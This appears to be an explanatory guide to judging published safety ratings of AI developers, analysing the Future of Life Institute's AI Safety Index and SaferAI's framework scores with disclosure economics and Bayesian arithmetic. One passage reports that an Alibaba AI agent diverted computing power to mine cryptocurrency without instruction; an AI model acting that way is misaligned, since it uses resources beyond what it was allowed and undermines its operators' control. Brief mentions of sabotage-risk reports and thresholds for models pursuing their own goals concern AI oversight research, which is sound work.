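# Published safety ratings of AI companies: how to judge whether they inform buyers or reflect what the companies choose to reveal

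## What a safety compliance rating is and what a buyer needs from it

A safety compliance rating is a published grade, score or rank that an outside organisation gives a company, or one of its products, for how well it complies with safety requirements. The requirements may come from a law, an industry code or the company's own published commitments. Quality ratings go back at least to 1909, when John Moody began grading bonds (Dranove and Jin, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, 2010). Ratings of artificial intelligence (AI) developers are only a few years old. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, gives letter grades to nine developers.

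Buyers are the obvious audience for a safety rating. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), an article by the British trade association techUK on the UK science department's plans, observes that most organisations buy AI rather than build it. Purchasing is therefore one of the main points at which anyone can insist on care. A hospital can try several models for summarising patient notes and judge the summaries. But it cannot see whether a developer searched its model for dangerous abilities before release, or whether managers overruled the staff who did the searching, and a year of daily use will probably not reveal this either. A bank or a school is in the same position.

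Economists call something of this kind a credence good, a term from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). They added it to Phillip Nelson's older classification of search goods, such as clothes, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and experience goods, such as wine, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it. The buyer of a credence good may still be unable to judge the purchase after consuming it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains that the literature uses the term in two senses. In the first sense, an expert knows better than the customer what the customer needs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the example of a car mechanic. The car runs again, but its owner cannot tell whether it needed the new part. In the second sense, customers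 know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, as with organic food or tuna from boats that spare dolphins, where the difference lies in how the food was produced.

Using a model reveals only part of its developer's safety practice. Users will sooner or later notice if the model invents medical facts or writes faulty code. They will not notice if the developer protects the model poorly against theft or skips testing whether it helps with weapons.

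AI developers know much more about their models than buyers do, including what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the models did in internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of this stays undisclosed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that careful developers spend money on safety, while less cautious ones can make similar claims for less. The result is adverse selection, because buyers who cannot tell the two apart have no reason to pay extra for care, which puts careful firms at a disadvantage.

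In theory, an outsider who supplies information can help. *Saints and Markets* (Feddersen and Gilligan, 2001) models an activist who informs consumers in a market for credence goods, whose quality consumers never observe. In the model, the activist can change what firms and consumers do and raise welfare. This is about the best theoretical case for publishing safety ratings, but it leaves open how good the information has to be.

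### Disclosure, certification, rating and ranking

Disclosure, in the everyday sense, is information that a company gives out about itself. It may be voluntary or required by law, as when American carmakers measure fuel economy and report the results to the Environmental Protection Agency. AI developers disclose mainly through system cards, which they write themselves and publish with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Dranove and Jin use the word more strictly, for the systematic measurement and reporting of quality across a good part of a market, and they include sellers' own statements only if someone independent can verify them. Only the parts of a system card that an outsider could check meet that standard.

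*Conformity assessment*, by the international standards organisation ISO, defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. A company either has a certificate or does not. It is easy to mistake what the certificate covers. ISO 9001, for example, sets requirements for an organisation's quality management system but none for its products, according to a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum. A developer could hold this type of certificate and still release a bad model. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) leaves certification of AI products outside its scope.

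A rating shows how well a company meets criteria that the rater chooses and weights. The rater can often work from public material without the company's consent, as *U.S. News & World Report* does with universities. A ranking shows only the order, so a company can rise because a rival got worse, and the top company can still be mediocre. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the top developer in the July 2026 safety index got a C+.

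Companies can disclose information and be rated and ranked without verification, which is a check of a company's claims by someone with independent access to the facts. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification from evaluation, meaning any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it. A rater who scores a company's published policy for thoroughness has evaluated the policy but has not verified that the company follows it.

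### When a rating is informative

A rating is informative if it should change a buyer's estimate of how safely a firm or product behaves. Suppose a hospital thinks that half of all developers are careful and half are careless, and that a careful developer gets a good grade 80% of the time. The hospital cannot yet tell how much a good grade should change its estimate, because it also needs to know how often careless developers get one.

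Suppose 50 of 100 developers are careful and 40 of those earn a good grade, while the other 50 are careless and earn one 20% of the time, which adds 10 more. Of the 50 developers with good grades, 40 are careful, so a good grade should raise the hospital's estimate that a developer is careful from 50% to 80%. If careless developers earned the good grade 70% of the time instead, 35 of them would have it along with the 40 careful ones. A good grade would then raise the estimate only to 40 out of 75, or about 53%, so the hospital would learn almost nothing from it.

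| Careless developers who get a good grade | Chance that a developer is careful, after a good grade | Chance that a developer is careful, after a poor grade |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 70% | 53% | 40% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% | 67% |

(In every row, half of developers are careful and 80% of the careful ones get a good grade.)

The table uses Bayes' theorem. After a good grade, the odds that a developer is careful equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two success rates. That ratio is 4 in the top row and about 1.14 in the next. At a ratio of 1, the grade is what Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a neutral signal, one that leaves every prior belief unchanged.

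Something like the perverse case in the bottom row has happened. TRUSTe, later TrustArc, sold privacy certificates to websites. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites a 2009 paper by Benjamin Edelman with evidence that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, so the certificate should have lowered a visitor's trust in a site.

The buyer's starting beliefs also matter. If only one developer in ten is careful, a good grade from the rating in the top row raises the probability that a developer is careful to about 31%, which is a large increase but still leaves the developer more likely to be careless. A buyer may also need a certain level of confidence before signing a contract. If a hospital starts at even odds and requires 60%, a good grade is enough only when no more than about 53% of careless developers get one. Above that share, the grade can still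 be slightly informative, but it doesn't raise the hospital's confidence enough for it to sign.

Buyers never see these two success rates, because nobody has a list of which developers are truly careful to compare the grades with. Buyers have to guess the rates from the rater's method and from whatever firms may have done to influence the grades.

### The unravelling argument

If careful developers can show evidence of their care, perhaps buyers don't need raters and can wait for developers to provide it. Grossman gives an argument for this in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). He imagines a seller of boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can say as much or as little about it as he likes, but cannot lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, a rational buyer concludes that it holds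 exactly six, because the seller would have said so if it held more. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even if he is a monopolist. Milgrom, also in 1981, proves much the same for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product, and describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

With many sellers, the best disclose first and the others follow in descending order, which economists call unravelling. Suppose five developers have true safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and buyers assume that every silent developer has the average score of the silent ones. While all five are silent, that average is 60, so the developers at 80 and 100 gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 40, so the developer at 60 then gains by publishing too. That lowers the average to 30, so the developer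 at 40 also publishes. Only the worst developer stays silent, and buyers can infer its score from its silence. On this reasoning, a law that forces firms to disclose is an unnecessary expense.

Real markets often stop short of this. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, and several look doubtful for AI.

The process in the example runs to the end only if publishing has no drawback for the developer. If publishing lowers a developer's payoff by 25 points, the process stops early. The developers at 100 and then 80 publish, but the one at 60 would net 35 by publishing and gets 40 by staying silent, so the silent group includes a middling firm as well as the worst. For AI companies, paperwork is probably the smallest drawback. They also want to protect intellectual property, and some safety details are dangerous to publish. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already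 withhold specifics of how someone might misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers that describe their in-house use of models and its safeguards can earn more trust than those that publish nothing, but may have legitimate concerns about doing so. A buyer therefore cannot assume the worst of a silent AI company, as Grossman's buyer does of an unlabelled box.

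Claims also have to be checkable. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can confirm on a scale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's statement that it tests its models rigorously is closer to the doctor's claim. Grossman shows that when nobody can check quality, a warranty against visible breakdown can take the place of disclosure. A laboratory market with 936 participants, run by Dulleck and colleagues, offers some support for this type of remedy. Making sellers liable for inadequate quality improved efficiency far more than letting customers verify what they had received. The experiment modeled markets like car repair, so the finding applies to AI only loosely, at best. Warranties for severe AI failures also seem hard to get, since some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether, according to Brundage and colleagues.

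Milgrom's proof also requires that the buyer be able to confirm that the seller has held nothing back. In his variant where buyers can take in only a few facts, the seller reports the most favourable ones. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) describes this pattern in AI, where suppliers can highlight good benchmark results, under-report safety risks and choose what goes into the documents they publish with a model.

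The seller must also know the quality of its own product. A developer that never ran a test has no bad result to hide, and compulsory disclosure can discourage testing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish every finding. Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Cigarette makers had reason to keep quiet about long-term harm even if their own brand was less harmful than others, because the news would have put people off smoking altogether.

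Finally, buyers have to notice when a firm withholds information and think worse of it for doing so. Patients may go on believing that their own hospital is above average whatever it leaves out, and restaurants have usually shown customers their hygiene reports only when regulators required it. Economists have run experiments on whether people notice missing information. Four of the nine AI companies in the July 2026 safety index did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios.

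A rater can be suspicious on the buyer's behalf to some extent, for example by marking a company down for what it won't reveal. Dranove and Jin accept that outside raters could make compulsory disclosure unnecessary if their information were precise and unbiased, but judge that condition hard to meet.

### Questions to put to any rating

Six questions help a buyer estimate unpublished success rates. They work best in this order because a bad early answer can make the later questions pointless.

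1. **What does the rating grade?** "Careful" may stand for well-written policies, for test results on one model, or for the conduct of a whole company. A hospital needs to know which, and whether it bears on the product it means to buy.
2. **Who supplied the evidence?** If the companies did, the rater has seen what they chose to show, and a gap in the record may reflect secrecy, caution or a test that never took place.
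3. **Who verified it?** Someone with independent access may have confirmed the companies' claims, or the rater may have taken them on trust.
4. **How do firms respond to being graded?** Some improve. Others engage in gaming, which means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure, and this is how a rating slides from the top row of the table towards the lower ones.
5. **Does the rating match conduct?** Incidents, broken commitments and independent tests of the models are the nearest thing a buyer has to a list of who was careful.
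6. **Can buyers use it?** The hospital has to find the rating, understand it and be free to choose another supplier, and the grade has to move its estimate far enough to change the choice.

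## Establish what the rating grades

A rating of an AI developer can grade the text of the firm's safety policy, how well the firm follows it, or the behaviour of its models, and a firm can do well on one of these and badly on another. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. In its framework, Elon Musk's company xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results, but it released its model Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which developers usually report such results. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) cite this as an example of how their own scores, which cover only frameworks, can overrate a firm with poor follow-through.

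A hospital choosing a model for patient notes needs to know how that model behaves. Tests of the model can help, and they produce a product-level rating, a grade for one model or service that goes out of date when the developer replaces the model. The hospital also needs a firm-level rating, a grade for the whole company, to judge the precautions it cannot observe, ideally based on what the company does. Policy text is much easier to grade because anyone can download it, but a grade for the text is informative only if firms mostly do what they write.

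### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains, which mix what the companies write, what they do and how their models behave.

| Domain | Indicators | What the indicators cover | Mainly grades |
|---|---|---|---|
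| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release, rewards for reporting flaws | Conduct |
| Current Harms | 9 | Four sets of benchmark results, privacy, watermarks, incidents, military use | Model behaviour and conduct |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the published policy identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk | Text |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling models that match or exceed human abilities | Text and conduct |
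| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and record | Text and conduct |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published technical details, signed codes, incident reporting, lobbying | Disclosure and conduct |

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, partly from a survey of the companies, and passed it to seven outside reviewers, most of them professors. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and gave each company one letter grade per domain. The grading scale set absolute standards, so all nine companies could have got an A. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could treat benchmark results as decisive for Current Harms while another gave more weight to lawsuits over users' suicides. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain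 grades with equal weight. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so an outsider cannot tell whether a C+ reflects agreement or a split between a B+ and a D+.

These are the results. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese, and Mistral is French.

| Developer | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
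|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
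| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The scores use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Anthropic's six letters are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, not the published 2.66. The two figures differ because the institute averages the domain scores before it rounds them to letters. It seems to round down, since it gives 2.66 a C+ (2.3) although that score is much closer to a B- (2.7).

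Calculating the scores from the letter grades gives too low a figure for all nine companies. Mistral's letters come to 0.12, but its published score is 0.33, so some reviewers must have given it marks above zero in domains where the table shows an F. OpenAI, at 2.28, is 0.02 short of a C+, and the index's text lists it as a C+ in one place while the table shows a C.

Small differences in score mean very little here. If three to seven reviewers graded a domain, one reviewer changing a company's grade by one step, say from a D to a D+, would change its overall score by about 0.01 or 0.02, which is enough to swap Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The gap of 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta is far too large for such a change to close.

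#### What the overall grade leaves out

The index includes tests of models, but they carry little weight in the score. Current Harms is a sixth of the total, and four of its nine indicators are benchmarks, so if a reviewer weighted the nine equally, the benchmarks would make up about 7% of the total. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production.

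A buyer who cares mostly about how a model behaves can look at the Current Harms column, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud get a C- and Meta a D-, although Meta is well ahead of both overall. Even this column doesn't measure only model behaviour. Reviewers praised Alibaba's benchmark results, but they marked Meta down for its record on children's safety, which had led to a $375 million jury finding. They also criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. One reviewer called passing the benchmarks no more than "basic functionality".

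Openness doesn't drive the index's ranking, although the top three companies all get their best grade in Information Sharing. Leaving that domain out and recalculating from the letter grades would lower each of the top three by 0.12 to 0.15 and keep the top four in the same order. Two of the domain's indicators are odd measures of safety, because a careful developer could decline to do what they record. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

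The Existential Safety domain makes more difference to how bad the industry looks. The Future of Life Institute included it even though, by its own account, the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address the subject. Without it, Anthropic's score would rise to between 2.85 and 2.93, a B-. Axios points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. A hospital that considers such risks remote or irrelevant to its purchase can reasonably ignore this domain. That is not a reason to ignore the whole index, because the same companies lead in most of the other domains.

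The rating leaves out some of what a buyer would most like to know. The institute could not grade how well companies protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft, because companies rarely disclose this. It also concedes that its focus on documented practices may undervalue a company's safety culture.

Mistral objects to what the index counts as safe practice. The company told Axios that the method penalises developers who publish their weights, since their customers can build in whatever controls they need. This has some force against the indicator on whether a developer stops people from removing a model's safeguards by further training, which is hard once anyone can download the model. But it doesn't explain the F for Safety Frameworks, because a company can publish a framework whether or not it publishes its weights. Stelling and colleagues list Mistral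 among six companies that promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so.

Grades from different editions also need to be compared with care. The Future of Life Institute's third edition, in December 2025, covered eight companies, not including Mistral, and used 35 indicators. In 2026 the institute added two indicators under Current Harms, on safety incidents and military use, and the panel gained a member. Between the editions, OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, Z.ai from a D to a D-, and xAI and DeepSeek from a D to an F, while Meta rose from a D to a D+. Part of a fall may come from these changes to the rating rather than from worse conduct.

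### What a framework score measures

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades something much narrower, the companies' frameworks alone. Its first ratings, in 2024, covered everything the companies had published, including system cards and research papers. They used a scale that ran up to 5, where a grade above 4 meant strong risk management. *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, a post introducing the system, reported that every company was far from that level. SaferAI later dropped the other documents, partly because large companies publish so much more than small ones that counting everything could favour them.

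In July 2025, SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The Future of Life Institute summed up the results in its newsletter as weak to very weak risk management at every company. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI explained the method in full that December. They took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. One criterion is whether the company has stated the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths from a biological attack or an amount of economic damage from a cyberattack.

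For each criterion a company gets one of seven scores:

- 0% if the framework doesn't mention the matter
- 10% if it barely acknowledges it
- 25% if it addresses it partially, with few details
- 50% for a structured approach with important gaps
- 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps
- 90% for comprehensive treatment
- 100% for the highest possible standard

A promise that the company "may" do something scores lower than a promise that it "will". One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The study gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see which ones they disagree with. Readers can't check the index this way because its reviewers' individual grades are secret.

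Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Microsoft and Amazon each got 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each got 16%, Magic got 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. Anthropic's figure is the average of its scores for identifying risks (26%), analysing them (21%), treating them (41%) and governance (49%).

Anthropic's score of 34% means that its framework's coverage, averaged over the criteria by weight, lies between partial and moderate by the standard the raters would expect of an industry with decades of practice. It is not the share of the time that Anthropic's models are safe, or the share of the risk that the company has dealt with. The raters describe their benchmark as aspirational. To show what is achievable now, they combined the best score any company earned on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which would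 score 54%. Anthropic's 34% is about 63% of that, which gives a fairer idea of where it stands among its peers.

The descriptions of the scores are slightly misleading because several of them mention "implementation". Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) accordingly reported that 100% meant a company had implemented measures in an exemplary fashion. But the researchers read only the frameworks and took them at face value, so a score of 75% means only that a company described a practice well. They also didn't grade whether the practice is any good. A company that sets a clear threshold for dangerous abilities can score well even if the threshold is too high to catch anything before release, and a promise of outside audits earns credit even if the auditor turns out to be incompetent.

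This emphasis on wording explains why Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind, although the AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Meta's framework has firmer commitments on modelling how harm might come about and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". G42 came third, but SaferAI helped to write its framework, according to a footnote in the study, so the company may have known better than most what the raters wanted to see.

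The detailed scores are more useful to a buyer than the totals. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also 0%. Only Anthropic documents such a role in detail. A buyer can ask a supplier about these gaps, such as who in the company can stop a release, and request the answer in writing.

### When firms rewrite the standard

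Grading AI developers on whether they comply with their own safety frameworks can be misleading, because they write those frameworks and can change them. A developer that keeps eight of its ten commitments has a compliance rate of 80%. If it deletes the two it broke, its rate rises to 100% even though its behavior hasn't changed.

In October 2024, for example, Anthropic reported in its framework's change log that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). A new version of the framework took effect the same day and extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the short interval led to rushed work and that the extra days had improved the evaluations, which may well be true. It also disclosed the lapse voluntarily, and outsiders probably wouldn't have noticed it otherwise. Still, the late evaluations would have been on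 time under the new rule.

xAI changed a standard that it had already published in draft. The draft of its framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the final version, from August 2025, left them out. In between, the company released Grok 4, whose results on tests of cyberattack skills exceeded the draft thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues.

#### The pledges to pause

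The most disputed changes concern promises to stop. Frameworks go back to a 2023 proposal by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic piloted the first one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, required the company to have matching safeguards in place if a model passed a certain level of ability, for example in helping people make biological weapons. Version 2.2 (2025) still presented this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Many people took it as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

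Anthropic withdrew that promise on February 24, 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the more demanding safeguards are now in the second group. The policy's main argument is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research.

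Anthropic (2026) adds in the announcement that its thresholds proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests don't show that the risk is high either. Some of the safeguards it once envisaged may also be impossible for a single company to put in place. It cites a report in which the think tank RAND judges that nobody can currently secure a model against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but chose not to because this would have defeated the purpose.

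The index's reviewers harshly criticized Anthropic and other companies for weakening their safety commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's framework now leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta has backslid on its own commitments. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel objects that if every company may relax its commitments when its rivals do, each has an excuse to go first, and the result is a race to the bottom.

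Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were critical at first but became more favourable to the new policy. They stress that Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard already in place, and that it now publishes reports on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. They also found that the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because since its second version the policy had contained a footnote allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, makes the same point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but admits that the pledge was easy to mistake for a binding promise. Williams and Freund blame Anthropic for not correcting that impression. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and on balance they prefer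 an honest policy to a commitment it would not keep.

If they are right, the old text earned credit for a largely empty promise, and a buyer who relied on it overestimated the company. The new text is weaker but may be a better guide to what Anthropic will do. A rating based on how firm commitments are would still give it a lower score, and would reward a competitor that left an empty pledge in place. The reviewers' worry is still serious, because a company has more to lose by breaking a promise it made publicly, and Williams and Freund agree that dropping the promise makes the release of dangerously risky models more likely.

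Part of the pledge remains. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, the company will delay development and deployment as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic decides whether these conditions apply. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up to oversee it.

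A company's control over its thresholds can matter as much as its control over its promises. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a documented case that it had mitigated the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic did publish a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk, which the old policy did not require. But a rater checking only whether the company obeyed its policy would have found nothing wrong before or after the change.

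The AI Safety Index's reviewers noted the retreat in their comments, but the grades barely reflect it. Anthropic still has the best mark for Safety Frameworks, a B-, and its overall grade was a C+ in both December 2025 and July 2026. A buyer who compared only the overall grades would have missed the largest change to any framework in that period.

Framework scores also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34% for version 2.2 of its framework, which is no longer in force. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 and had revised its successor four times by July 8.

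## Find out who supplied the evidence

Raters usually describe their sources in general terms, such as public documents and a survey. A buyer learns more by tracing one grade to the page it came from. Buyers can do this with the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index because the institute publishes the evidence sheets it gave its reviewers.

Google DeepMind, for example, got a C+ for Risk Assessment. One of the six indicators behind that grade is elicitation, or how hard a company tries to draw out a model's dangerous abilities before concluding that the model lacks them. The evidence sheet cites Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which mentions one technique and refers readers to a longer report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, for the rest. Another indicator covers tests by outsiders, for which the reviewers had Google's survey answers and its own summary of what the testers found.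 Google supplied the evidence for both indicators. The C+ may still be fair, but it depends on Google having described its work accurately.

### Where the evidence for the AI Safety Index comes from

The table sorts the index's 37 indicators by who supplied most of the evidence. The first column includes anything a company wrote, signed or said in public, as well as its survey answers.

| Domain | Company documents, statements or survey answers | Outside measurement | Press, courts or whistleblowers |
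|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Current Harms | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance and Accountability | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **30** | **4** | **3** |

The four outside measurements are the sets of benchmark results. The last column covers safety incidents, military use, and companies' track record with whistleblowers. If every reviewer had weighted the indicators within each domain equally, evidence from the companies would make up about 85% of the overall score, outside measurements 7%, and evidence from the press, courts and whistleblowers 8%.

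A few placements are debatable. The sheet on military use mixes companies' announcements with press reports that the companies dispute. The lobbying indicator draws mostly on public statements and testimony, but reviewers also commented on OpenAI's connection to a political fund, which OpenAI is unlikely to have volunteered. Moving the lobbying indicator to another category would change the totals to 29, 4 and 4.

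Company evidence is not always weak. For somewhat more than half of the 30 indicators, reviewers grade the document itself. Anyone can check whether Anthropic publishes its system prompt (the standing instructions that steer a model) or whether a company signed the European Union's code of practice. The other indicators concern work that outsiders cannot see, such as how a company tested a model for knowledge of biological weapons, so reviewers have to rely on the company's own account.

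The outside measurements have limits too. None of the four sets includes a result for Muse Spark, Meta's flagship model at the time, so Meta's D- for Current Harms rests entirely on documents and news. HELM Safety, one of the two Stanford sets, uses models made by OpenAI and Meta, two of the rated companies, as judges in four of its five tests. Model versions also vary between sheets. Reviewers graded xAI's risk assessment on documents about Grok 4.1 but saw benchmark results for Grok 4.3.

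Journalists and courts reveal information that companies would not volunteer. For instance, court filings unsealed in January 2026 alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to romantic chatbots despite warnings from Meta's staff. Meta called this account selective.

But even the sheet on incidents contains self-reports. Alibaba's researchers revealed in a paper that one of their AI agents had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. If they had kept quiet, Alibaba's record would have looked cleaner. The reviewers credited the company for handling the problem properly, which at least reduces the penalty for disclosing it.

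Tracing a grade can also turn up mistakes. The same sheet appears to list survey answers about emergency drills under Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer the survey. They may belong to Z.ai, because the index's summary praises Z.ai's incident response arrangements.

### How the index treats silence

The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It also has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. It tried to limit the problem by choosing indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies.

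The grading scale makes the second limitation worse. It runs from A to F with no mark for "cannot tell", and on the Risk Assessment sheet an F means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled". Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. The only entry for all three under tests for dangerous abilities is "Not Mentioned", which does not establish that serious harm is uncontrolled. For a buyer who needs reassurance, no evidence may be as bad as bad evidence, but the F does not mean the reviewers knew the model was unsafe.

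The index's summary can also treat a company's silence as evidence that it did not do something. A human uplift trial compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without help from an AI model. The sheet on these trials lists "Not Mentioned" for most companies, but the summary states that no company conducts them for its flagship model. That claim is better supported for Anthropic, whose system card describes which kinds of evaluation it ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

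Reviewers sometimes interpret missing information differently. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have published almost nothing about whistleblowing. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies.

### Did answering the survey raise the score?

In April 2026 the institute sent the nine companies a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and they hold the top five places in the index, with a mean score of 1.83. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, and they hold the bottom four places, with a mean of 0.58.

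This is unlikely to be a coincidence. There are 126 ways to pick five companies out of nine, so if answering had nothing to do with the score, the chance that the five companies that answered would have the top five scores is 1 in 126, or 0.8%. The perfect split depends on Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud, but if those two swapped places, the chance of a split at least that lopsided would still be only 2 in 126, or 1.6%.

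The arithmetic doesn't explain the pattern, though. One possible explanation is that answering the survey raises a company's score. It does so directly, because answering is one of the ten indicators under Information Sharing. If reviewers weighted those ten equally, an A instead of an F on this one would raise the overall score by about 0.07. That is enough to put Z.ai ahead of Alibaba Cloud, but only about a twentieth of the 1.25 gap between the two groups.

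Survey answers can also fill gaps in the public record. Google DeepMind and Meta have not published a whistleblowing policy, but the survey let them describe their arrangements, so the reviewers had something to grade. Some answers are unflattering, such as when Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. It got the same F for Risk Assessment as three companies that had not answered.

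The other possibility is that more careful companies are more willing to answer. If the survey itself produced the gap, the gap should shrink where the answers matter least, but it shrinks only slightly. Based on the letter grades, the companies that answered lead by 1.43 points in Governance and Accountability, the subject of most of the whistleblowing questions, and by 1.22 points in Current Harms, where the grades depend more on benchmarks and news reports.

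A company's survey answers cannot change its benchmark results. On HELM Safety, the four companies with results that answered the survey average 0.90 out of 1, and the four that did not answer average 0.83. On AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, the averages are 0.88 and 0.70. Much of the difference is due to Mistral, which did not answer. Without it, the companies that did not answer average 0.88 on HELM Safety and 0.80 on AIR-Bench.

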